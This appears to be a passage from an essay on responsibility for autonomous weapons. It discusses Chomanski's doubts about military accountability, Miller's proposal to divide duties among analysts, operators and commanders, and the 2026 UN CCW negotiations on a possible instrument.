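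The proposal is fair only if the captain can refuse. A junior officer whose promotion depends on saying yes doesn't have much of a choice. If officers are free to refuse, their refusals would also be useful, because an army that can't find one well-informed person willing to answer for a weapon probably has reason to doubt the weapon.

### Would an army hold the volunteer to it?

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that the captain would face any consequences. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violations of law. Two senior commanders recommended against punishing anyone, and the defence secretary agreed.

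Chomanski thinks this fits a pattern. He cites an Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that the American military justice system relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial. Commanders have little reason to pursue a case that might expose their own mistakes. If armies rarely punish anyone for killing civilians, they are unlikely to punish a captain for a broken generator, and the captain's acceptance of responsibility would be only a formality.

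Chomanski's evidence shows that we can't count on an army to enforce such an agreement against its own officers, especially if the army also runs the investigation. It doesn't show that anyone escaped a deserved punishment for the Kabul strike, since a tragic mistake can be an honest one. Chomanski also accepts that people outside the army can still blame the captain, and that the captain may feel responsible.

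He also worries that officers might become too cautious if armies did enforce these agreements, because people tend to blame officers for harm a weapon causes and not for harm it could have prevented. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

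Chomanski doesn't conclude that armies should abandon the proposal, but he wants more attention paid to the balance between using a weapon when it shouldn't be used and not using it when it should be. An army could reduce the second kind of mistake by asking officers to explain harmful delays as well as harmful attacks. Having someone outside the chain of command ask the questions would also help.

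### Sharing responsibility among several jobs

Miller wants armed forces to build the joint responsibility of analysts, operators and commanders into their jobs before anything goes wrong, rather than look for a single volunteer. Each person would have a particular task and share a common one, making sure that the weapon doesn't attack the wrong people.

In the radar truck example, responsibility might be divided among three people. The analyst has to confirm that the truck is military and report anything that casts doubt on it. The operator has to watch the picture and abort if the situation changes. The commander has to choose the street, the time limit and the number of drones for each operator. Each of them knows what the others are supposed to do. If the analyst notices an ambulance station next door, they have to report it as well as confirm the truck.

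When people can do what their jobs require, these duties make them morally responsible, not just liable. The analyst who kept quiet about the ambulance station knew about it and could have reported it, and so is partly responsible for the deaths. But an operator whose screen is too blurred to show ambulances is in the same position as the postman, and an army can't make that operator responsible for spotting them by adding a line to a job description.

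Sharing the duty is fairer than leaving it with one captain, who may know little about how the analysts work. But each person may then rely on the others. An army can partly prevent this by giving two people the same check and recording what each found. It should also let any of the three call off an attack without persuading the other two.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States could require each other to make arrangements like these. For more than a decade they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Part of the difficulty is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

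A group of government experts worked on possible rules for autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. Its December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), stated that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons at every stage from design to use, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

The group agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that the report included elements on human judgement and control, and on responsibility. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

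The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted it to order one year of negotiations on a binding agreement, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. More than 100 states supported a new treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States didn't support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

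After talks that ended early on 21 November, the states gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to start negotiating one.

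The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons even without a treaty on them. The sentence in the 2025 draft would rule out blaming the machine, which hardly anyone in the talks wants to do, but it wouldn't settle whether the analyst, the operator or the commander should answer for a particular attack. Holding a state responsible may get compensation for the victims, but it doesn't identify a person who did wrong.

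The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is right about the operator, who can't fairly be held responsible for an attack they had no way to understand or stop. But a commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that nobody can control is still responsible for that decision.

An instrument could deal with both by requiring each state to record, before it uses a weapon, who sets its limits, who can stop it and what those people need to know. It should also protect anyone who refuses to sign because they haven't been given the information or the power to do the job.
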